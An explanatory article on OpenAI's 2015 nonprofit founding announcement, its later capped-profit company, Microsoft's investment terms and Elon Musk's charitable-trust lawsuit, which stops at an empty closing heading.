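# OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement and its later commercial turn

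## What the 2015 announcement promised

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence organisation best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. It started as a charity. Its founders were Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla; Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) published a short post, "Introducing OpenAI", under the names of Brockman, Sutskever and the OpenAI team. Critics of OpenAI's later commercial turn usually start from this post.

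The founders worried about who would build powerful AI first. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes an email Altman wrote on 25 May 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and that the people working on it get startup-like pay if it succeeded. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's later lawsuit published on FindLaw, adds that the founders wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement".

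### What a US nonprofit may and may not do

The founders set up OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit that has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it generally pays no federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it has no shareholders, cannot pay dividends, and cannot give any of its net income to directors, officers or other private persons, apart from reasonable pay for work. It also cannot take part in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of its activity. If it closes, any assets left after it pays its debts go to another charity or to government.

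A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay high salaries, though people often assume otherwise. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a compilation of the nonprofit's tax returns, lists a surplus of about $2.6 million for 2016 and pay of $1.9 million for Sutskever that year. A nonprofit may also own a company that has investors, which is how OpenAI LP, the for-profit company formed in 2019, could exist.

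The IRS and state attorneys general enforce these rules. Writing to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) cited a 1953 ruling by the state's supreme court that a charitable corporation holds its assets in trust for its declared purpose. So it matters what purpose the nonprofit declared, and in which document.

### The text, clause by clause

Brockman and Sutskever opened the announcement by describing OpenAI as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit all of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that because its research was "free from financial obligations", OpenAI could "better focus on a positive human impact".

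The announcement described OpenAI as a nonprofit that aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", including their code, and OpenAI would share any patents it held with everyone. Nine donors had together "committed $1 billion": Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and the organisations Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research.

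These commitments differ a lot in strength. The promise to share patents is firm, but it covers only patents OpenAI held. Researchers would be encouraged to publish, but nothing in the announcement's language on publishing obliges OpenAI to release any particular system or its code. Creating value for everyone is described as an aim, and the founders wrote only that they were "hoping" to grow OpenAI into an institution that puts a good outcome for all above its own self-interest.

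At least one reporter went further than the post that day. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available and that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion. The post encouraged researchers to publish but did not promise to publish everything, and it described the funders as donors, who, unlike investors, expect no money back.

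The founders also left important things open. They wrote that "we believe the goal and the structure are right", but in the same sentence they called the outcome uncertain, and they did not call the structure permanent. They expected "to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies", so commercial partners were part of the plan from the start. They did not say in the post what OpenAI would do if donations ran short, which turned out to be the important question.

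### Three readings of "unconstrained"

The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" can mean at least three things, and arguments about OpenAI tend to slide between them:

- (a) revenue does not steer the research;
- (b) OpenAI owes no investor a profit;
- (c) OpenAI stays a nonprofit.

Reading (a), that revenue does not steer the research, is the most natural of the three. It fits the grammar, since the phrase describes how OpenAI would advance digital intelligence, and the next sentence, where freedom from financial obligations lets researchers concentrate on human impact. Earning revenue would not in itself break the promise, because the phrase refers to a "need" for revenue, and an organisation can earn money without depending on it.

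The line about value for everyone rather than shareholders best supports reading (b), that no investor is owed a profit. The funders were "donating", and "financial obligations" most naturally means obligations to somebody.

Reading (c), that OpenAI stays a nonprofit, rests on the announcement's opening description, the words "As a non-profit" and the founders' belief that the structure was right. All of this is in the present tense, so (c) is the weakest of the three readings as a promise about the future. A donor in 2015 could still fairly have assumed it, because people who give to a charity do not usually expect it to become something else.

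An organization can fit one reading without fitting the other. A nonprofit hospital that depends on patients' fees has no shareholders, but its need for fees still shapes what it does. A private company funded by a rich founder could ignore revenue without being a charity.

### The documents with legal force

One issue in Musk's lawsuit was whether a blog post can bind anyone. The nonprofit's legal papers differ from the post in both status and wording. Jonathan Levy filed the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation and states its legal purpose, in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the announcement. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes a copy.

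The certificate is much firmer than the post on private gain. Under it, the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, even if the corporation winds up. This strongly supports the idea that the nonprofit itself owes nobody a profit. It also provides some permanence, at least for the assets.

The certificate makes a weaker commitment to openness than the name OpenAI might suggest. It says the corporation will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing means publishing code for anyone to use and change, but "seek to" and "when applicable" each leave the corporation room not to do so. The certificate makes no commitment on patents and does not include the "unconstrained" phrase. The corporation's specific purpose is to "provide funding for research, development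 and distribution" of AI technology, which sounds more like the work of a grant-maker than of a laboratory.

The founders' private discussions also left room to keep the code unpublished. In the ruling that FindLaw published, the judge describes their agreement that the foundation would own whatever OpenAI built and use it "for the good of the world", which it could do without publishing the code.

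The nonprofit repeated the "unconstrained" phrase in a filing to a regulator. Charities operating in California must register with the state's attorney general within thirty days of first receiving assets, but the nonprofit registered in August 2017, nearly twenty months after it first received them. Asked on the form to describe its primary activity, it restated the goal from the announcement almost word for word and added that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Public Citizen calls this the nonprofit's "express purpose". That seems a little too strong, since the words answer a question about activities, and the formal purpose clause is in the attached certificate. Still, the statement is more than publicity, because an officer signed the form under penalty of perjury.

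The board could rewrite the purpose in the certificate, within the limits of charity law, because under the bylaws of January 2016 the directors were also the corporation's members, who elected directors and voted on amendments. Not for Private Gain dates an amended version to 23 April 2020. The board kept the ban on private gain but adopted a new purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

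It is less clear when OpenAI removed the open-source clause, and accounts point to both 2020 and 2022. The clause was still in the copy OpenAI sent to California in August 2017. It probably lasted through 2018, because the nonprofit's return for that year, in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, reports no material change to its governing documents. The open letter's quotations from the 2020 version do not establish when the clause was removed.

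### How much of the billion arrived

The announcement contains no schedule for the $1 billion, no split between the nine funders and no terms.

OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion its funders had committed. ProPublica lists contributions of $13.8 million for 2016, $33.2 million for 2017, $49.9 million for 2018 and $33.6 million for 2019. The total is $130.5 million, or about 13% of the commitment, and the named funders gave at most that much, since the tax returns also count gifts from anyone else. Musk gave roughly $38 million, some of it in 2020. Donations nearly stopped after 2019, totaling $7.7 million over the five years to 2024.

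The founders had warned that they expected "to only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years", and they kept to that. The nonprofit's expenses from 2016 to 2018 came to about $91 million. The shortfall therefore did not prevent OpenAI's planned early spending, but the plan later changed. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California that the founders had known they would need significant funding, "which they then thought could be raised through donations", but that computing power turned out to cost too much for donations to cover. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, written while it was seeking approval for a new structure.

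### Later changes of wording

The announcement's wording has changed since 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full text on the day it was published, and in that copy AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an extension of individual human wills* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), dated 12 December, has the same words. On OpenAI's own page, as stored in June 2026, the sentence ends "as possible". Someone also updated the Twitter handle and removed a contact address. It is unclear from these copies when in those ten and a half years the sentence was edited, or why.

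Changes in the nonprofit's stated mission are easier to date from its tax returns. Every year it files a Form 990, the public return of a US tax-exempt organisation, which includes a mission statement. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) extracted and compared each year's wording.

| Tax year | Words dropped | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | First version | First version |
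| 2018, 2019 | "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", with the rest of its sentence | None |
| 2020 | "as a whole"; "We think" | "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | "advance digital intelligence"; "most likely to benefit"; "help the world build" | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; "benefits"; "develop and responsibly deploy" |
| 2022, 2023 | None of substance | "safely" |
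| 2024 | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; "safely"; nearly everything else | "ensure that artificial general intelligence"; "all of" |

The tax year can be misleading here, because the nonprofit files its return late in the following year. Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which has both "safely" and "unconstrained" in the mission, on 13 November 2024. The 2024 return, which has neither word in the mission, was signed on 17 November 2025. That was about three weeks after the recapitalization, the exchange that gave the for-profit company ordinary shares.

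Most press coverage of the 2024 return concerned the word "safely", and some of it was wrong. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the word was in every previous filing, but it was in the mission statement only in 2022 and 2023. Every version before 2024 did include the phrase "safe AI technology", so Gioino was right that the new mission, unlike the old ones, does not refer to safety. The headline's count is off by one, since six versions make five changes. The word "safely" still appears in the return's description of the year's programmes, which mentions AI "that safely benefits humanity".

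The loss of "unconstrained" bears more directly on the 2015 pledge, but its date has limited significance because the phrase stayed on the returns for 2019 to 2023, when OpenAI already had a for-profit company with investors. The phrase had never been in the certificate, and the sentence that replaced it on the tax form matches the legal purpose the board had adopted in April 2020. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI's lawyers went further in the OpenAI letter of 2025 and wrote that the founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Those words come from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI released in 2018, and appear in neither the announcement nor the original certificate.

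## The capped-profit company of 2019

The founders' plan to run OpenAI on donations lasted less than two years. By 2017, according to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, they were increasingly worried that building AGI would take more money than they could raise from donors. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, with Tesla as its "cash cow". They fell out over control, but all four seem to have accepted that donations would not be enough.

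### Why donations fell short

OpenAI had been getting its computing power cheaply. Court filings that the technology news site GeekWire reviewed before the trial show that Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million. They also show that in August 2016 Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years.

These discounts were not enough for what OpenAI wanted next. In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and said no, and OpenAI went to Google instead. The nonprofit received about $33 million in donations in 2017.

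Unlike OpenAI, many rival corporate AI labs belong to companies with large cloud businesses, so they do not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Musk, the biggest early donor, also reduced his commitment in early 2018, when he left the board.

In its 2025 letter to California, OpenAI illustrated rising costs with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Its lawyers also said GPT-3 cost billions of dollars to develop. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the for-profit company's capital, which puts the total raised at about $1.2 billion, and Microsoft did not invest again until March 2021.

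OpenAI needed capital because it had chosen to build the most capable systems itself, which it argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to do. A nonprofit that funded other people's research, as the certificate of incorporation described, could have operated on about $30 million a year.

### What the Charter kept and dropped

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources". Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April 2018, described the Charter as a recent document that governed how OpenAI approached its mission.

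The Charter keeps the announcement's central aim that AI should benefit everyone. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI first. But the Charter does not include the word "nonprofit" or the "unconstrained" phrase, and it does not mention patents or code.

The biggest change concerns publication. In 2015 the founders promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while making it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards. This was fair notice that OpenAI would become less open, but safety and security were the only reasons it gave. Nothing in the Charter suggested that OpenAI might keep a model closed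 because an investor had bought the rights to it, which it agreed to do a year later.

In March 2018, Altman shared with Microsoft plans for a commercial venture that would sell AI training hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

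Scott testified in May 2026, according to GeekWire, that he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman. Hoffman turned out to be investing in the new company. The email is therefore weaker evidence that donors felt misled, since the one Scott was thinking of evidently did not. It is still good evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI's purpose years before anyone sued over it.

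### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI announced the for-profit company on 11 March 2019. It said it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). It wanted to offer employees "startup-like equity", which a charity cannot do. It knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it designed a hybrid, which it called "capped-profit".

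OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a structure in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits but have little say. Its limited partners were investors and employees. Its general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that the nonprofit's board controlled (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*).

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz stress that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, in light of its charitable purposes. OpenAI LP's primary duty was to advance the Charter's aims, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever,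 three of the eight directors in March 2019, worked for OpenAI LP. The charitable foundation of a fourth director, Hoffman, had invested in it, and OpenAI did not explain whether that counted as a stake.

Even critics of OpenAI have valued these terms. A follow-up to the open letter Not For Private Gain described a legally enforceable obligation to advance the charitable mission above all else, and argued for keeping it.

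Each limited partner negotiated a cap on its return. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. TechCrunch reported that some people worried the change would make OpenAI no different from other AI startups.

### The arithmetic of the caps

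Microsoft soon became by far the largest investor. The January 2026 order gives the terms of its three main investments, from which the multiples follow:

| Date | Investment | Initial cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

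The multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would. If an investor collects everything after ten years, a sixfold return is about 20% a year and a hundredfold return is about 58%. A successful investment can reach a sixfold cap, but a hundredfold cap limits only the most successful investments ever made.

However, the 2023 cap of $60 billion was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, reaching $72 billion after one increase, $86.4 billion after two and $124.4 billion after four. A cap growing at this rate could never limit Microsoft's return to less than 20% a year, however long Microsoft waited to be paid. GeekWire reported testimony that the increase could roughly double Microsoft's total return within four years. That would be right if all $92 billion grew, but according to the order only the 2023 cap did, so four increases would bring the total to about $156 billion. The recapitalization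 of October 2025 removed the caps before most of these increases could happen.

Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, used company documents to describe who would receive OpenAI's profits after the 2023 deal, and in what order:

1. OpenAI's first investors would earn back their initial capital.
2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share would then drop to 49%, until it had earned $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also take 49%, until they had earned about $150 billion.
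4. As these groups reached their caps, their shares would go to the nonprofit.

With a 49% share of profits, the other investors and employees would reach their cap only after OpenAI had earned more than $300 billion in profit. For 2022, OpenAI had projected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of about $545 million.

The caps in Kahn's account add up to $242 billion, close to the order's finding of an overall cap "north of $250 billion", which the company had to meet before the nonprofit shared in residual returns. The order gives that figure in its account of 2019, but the figure seems to fit 2023 better. In 2019 Microsoft's cap was $20 billion. The other investors had put in about $176 million, and even a hundredfold return on that would be less than $18 billion. Unless employees and others held nearly all the rest, the total must have grown as the company raised more money.

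In July 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, its cloud service, where the cap did not apply. Fortune (2023) reported that much of the value of Microsoft's investment came as Azure computing, and that Azure would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At the trial, Musk was asked about his earlier testimony that capped profits were acceptable. According to Fortune (2026), he answered, "It depends on how high the cap is."

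Other critics argue almost the opposite. The Midas Project, a watchdog group quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, wrote that the caps entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows. Both criticisms can be right, depending on how much OpenAI earns. Under an overall cap of $250 billion, the nonprofit would get next to nothing if total profits were $100 billion, but about $1.75 trillion if they were $2 trillion.

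Altman said that a company that built AGI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no one group of investors should have that. This extreme case has since become easier to imagine. KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, more than three times the overall cap.

### What left the nonprofit

OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all of its employees, to the for-profit company. It did not mention the transfer of intellectual property in its March 2019 announcement. It said that the new company employed "most of our staff", around 100 people, and that the nonprofit would govern the company, run educational programmes and host policy initiatives.

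OpenAI's lawyers say that the nonprofit got fair value in return. It received a capped stake in the company, based on an independent valuation, in addition to its right to everything above the caps. If the valuation was sound, this is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave its assets away. But the arrangement left the nonprofit as an owner and overseer that did little work of its own. GeekWire reported that under cross-examination in 2026, Nadella said he knew of nobody who had worked there full time before March of that year, and of no grants, research or open-source technology that had come from it. He did not run the nonprofit, so he may have missed something, but Microsoft had worked with OpenAI for almost ten years.

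### Microsoft's rights and the turn to closed models

In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told Scott that sharing its work openly was a basic tenet of OpenAI. Microsoft's July 2019 agreement with OpenAI restricted that sharing. It made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and gave it an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. In 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, and Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Amendments to the agreement in 2021 and 2023 widened Microsoft's rights.

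The nonprofit's legal purpose changed in the same period. In its motion for summary judgment in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions of its certificate of incorporation. The amended version of April 2020 replaced "open source" with "distribute", which covers paid products as well as free code.

Microsoft also gained an effective veto over the company's major decisions, including changes of structure, payouts and mergers. These needed approval from partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, and at one point 98%. OpenAI's lawyers reply that Microsoft never controlled OpenAI, had no vote on the nonprofit's board and negotiated at arm's length. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is some reassurance, though people may avoid proposing what they expect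 an investor to block.

Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that as the 2019 deal closed, Dario Amodei found that Microsoft could veto any merger made under the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, had pushed for that promise. If this is right, OpenAI could keep the most demanding promise in its Charter only with the consent of an investor that stood to lose money by it.

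### "Unconstrained" after 2019

OpenAI LP came closest to satisfying reading (b), that OpenAI owes no investor a profit. OpenAI told investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to. In the agreement for a subsidiary in which Microsoft invested, it advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the target from planning documents of early 2023. The target is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because $92 billion is the sum of the three caps and Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Unlike donors, though, these investors had a claim on future profits, and up to a limit they came first, even though the founders had wanted to build value for everyone rather than shareholders.

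Reading (a), that revenue does not steer the research, was accurate for a while. In March 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. By February 2021 Altman was telling Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her the goal was important for Microsoft's continued investment. A laboratory that has to hit a revenue target to pay for its next computers needs to generate a financial return.

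OpenAI's lawyers argue that richer companies with no commitment to safe and beneficial AGI would have overtaken OpenAI if it had not raised more capital. They may well be right, but that is a reason for giving up the promise and doesn't show that OpenAI kept it.

Reading (c) is that OpenAI stays a nonprofit. The charity did survive, and it kept legal control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. Its board fired Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days after almost all the employees threatened to quit and Microsoft offered to hire them.

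## Musk's lawsuit and the question of a binding promise

On 29 February 2024, about three months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleged that the founders had made a "founding agreement" and that Altman and Brockman had broken it by putting profit first. He dropped the suit on 11 June, a day before a scheduled hearing on OpenAI's objections. In August he filed a larger suit in federal court, later expanded to 26 claims against OpenAI.

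Breach of contract was the obvious claim for Musk to make, but it was hard to prove because a contract needs terms that both sides accepted, and he had no signed document setting any out. The 2015 announcement could not supply those terms, since the founders addressed it to the public and asked for nothing in return. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim of an express contract but let Musk pursue an implied one, which a court infers from how people behaved. He dropped the implied contract claim in October 2025. In their motion for summary judgment, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that he had "jettisoned" it after failing to back it with facts. That is a little unfair, because the judge had ordered him to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back.

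That left charitable trust at the centre of the case. Fortune (2025) described the question as whether Musk, by paying about $45 million to establish a nonprofit, had made a binding legal agreement with Altman and Brockman. (The judge later put his gifts at about $38 million.) A trust differs somewhat from an agreement, because it depends on what the donor made clear when giving the money and the donor need not receive anything in return.

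### How a gift becomes a trust

According to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, a charitable trust under California law requires a donor who shows an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Musk's money was the property, and the dispute was over what he had intended and for what purpose.

Most gifts to charities do not create a trust in this sense. The judge relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law. Under its rules, a gift creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. Musk testified that he gave on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit.

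The judge held that a donor's purpose may be one the charity already has. A gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though the hospital already does medical research. This rule is harder to apply to a charity with a single purpose, since almost any gift to OpenAI was a gift for AI research. Musk's terms about OpenAI's form could set his gifts apart, but for those he needed evidence of what he had told the other founders.

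OpenAI's 2015 announcement mattered less to Musk's lawsuit than the certificate of incorporation and any terms Musk had set for his donations, because it was a public statement that recorded no donor's conditions. The certificate tied the nonprofit's property to a stated purpose, but it only partly supported Musk's case. Its open-source clause was heavily qualified, and it did not forbid the nonprofit from owning a company with investors.

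Musk also had to show that he was entitled to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a "special interest" in a trust could sue too. In 2005, an appeal court let a donor who had endowed a professorship sue the UCLA Foundation over the university's failure to fill the post with a qualified person. The 1959 Restatement did not let donors sue merely as donors, but the 2012 version does. OpenAI's lawyers objected that no California court had endorsed that change. The judge replied that California courts regularly use the updated text and did not have to adopt it phrase by phrase. Her answer is reasonable, but a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind California's courts.

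OpenAI's second objection was that Musk had never paid it directly. He gave first through YC.org, which collected money for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets a tax deduction at once and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. This argument has some force, because the deduction depends on giving up control. The judge disagreed because Musk had kept the right to advise, had used it, and was suing over the gift he had advised on. She reasoned that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

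### The ultimatum and the assurances

Musk paid OpenAI $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, and $12.7 million towards its office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. By September 2017 the founders were arguing about a for-profit company and who would control it. On 20 September Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would give no more until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding for a startup.

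Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it. In January 2018, Brockman still told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Altman expressed enthusiasm and Brockman a preference, but neither wrote that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit.

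Brockman's private notes, which came out during the lawsuit, are more damaging. In September 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after the assurances, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him. He wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

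The judge thought these notes could suggest an intention to deceive. They could also show Brockman trying to avoid a lie he foresaw. On either reading, Brockman knew that Musk cared about the nonprofit structure, and he thought it would be wrong to drop it without telling Musk.

The assurances are less useful to Musk than they look because most of his money had arrived by then, so he cannot have given it in reliance on anything Altman or Brockman wrote in late 2017. He paid just under $10 million more, about a quarter of the total, after leaving the board in February 2018. The ultimatum gave him a written condition for that later money, but for the rest he depended on the founding documents and the founders' earlier emails.

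### What Musk had proposed and seen

OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the gifts carried no written restrictions. The nonprofit's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and its 2016 application for tax exemption did not mention an agreement with Musk. These papers are good evidence of how OpenAI understood the money but weaker evidence of what Musk had told the founders, since OpenAI prepared them.

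Musk himself had wanted a commercial OpenAI. According to OpenAI's lawyers, he proposed attaching it to Tesla in February 2018, less than five months after his ultimatum. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But the order also records that he insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Considering a change doesn't mean he agreed to one, but his proposals make it harder to believe that he thought the nonprofit form was fixed from the start.

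Altman then kept Musk at least partly informed. He sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and got no reply to either. On 11 March, when the press covered the new company, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in it, but did not ask him to stop.

Musk answered that Altman had told him too little. The March 2019 email contained an assurance that investors "should never expect a profit", but the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that staff and intellectual property had left the nonprofit. This was a real gap in what Musk was told, though he could have asked about both points.

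### Microsoft and the "unconstrained" phrase

The announcement entered the case mainly through Microsoft. A day after OpenAI's founding, Nadella passed it to other Microsoft executives. A set of Microsoft slides from August 2016 described OpenAI in the announcement's words, including the "unconstrained" phrase, and named Musk as a founder and co-chair.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of duty, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. The slides helped to show that Microsoft knew what kind of organisation OpenAI was. The judge considered them alongside Kevin Scott's 2018 email about the donors and notes of an October 2020 meeting, where Nadella spoke of the need to "think through" how Musk would see a "closed openai". She decided that a jury could find that Microsoft had known of the wrong, and sent this claim to trial but dismissed two others against the company.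 Microsoft replied that nobody had ever told it of a duty to Musk, and its contracts with OpenAI included a warranty that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. The phrase therefore served as evidence of what Microsoft knew about OpenAI's mission, not as a promise that a court could enforce.

### The rulings before trial

In November 2024 Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial, which required him to show that he would probably win. She refused in March 2025, writing that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up". She found the emails offered as evidence "highly suggestive" but not enough. Courthouse News reported that she had found no contract or gift document, only a series of emails, but had rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments.

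The judge was more sympathetic about the stakes. As Local News Matters reported, she agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered a fast trial on the core claims that autumn. The journalist Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, took her to mean that an injunction would have been justified if Musk had clearly had the right to sue. That seems slightly off, because she accepted his right to sue as a donor for the time being but doubted whether there was a trust at all.

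The trial slipped to spring 2026. In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. The judge refused on 15 January 2026. She ruled that Musk could sue, and that a jury should hear the evidence on whether he had attached terms to his gifts, whether he had relied on the assurances and when he had found out. Because a judge deciding such a request must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side, in this case Musk, her ruling meant only that he might win.

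### What Musk asked for

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had asked for money for himself. His expert multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk. The result was more than $100 billion, over 2,600 times what Musk gave. The nonprofit would have had to pay it, even though the suit was meant to protect the charity.

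On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, dropped any claim to personal benefit. He now wanted:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to safety-first development and open research;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
- an order making Altman and Brockman hand over to the charity the equity and other benefits they had gained;
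- the return to the charity of all other improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the unwinding of the October 2025 recapitalization.

OpenAI (2026) replied three days later that this was an ambush. Its lawyers argued that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit belonged to the nonprofit, and that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring such claims on its behalf. They added that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. They also objected that the injunction would have a federal judge supervise OpenAI's products and fundraising indefinitely. This last objection is hard to answer, because "safety-first" is not a standard a judge could easily apply to a product release.

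The new demands suited the theory of the case much better than the old one, since the usual remedy for a breach of trust is to restore the trust. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk was still seeking damages for OpenAI's charitable arm at the time of the verdict.

### The deadline

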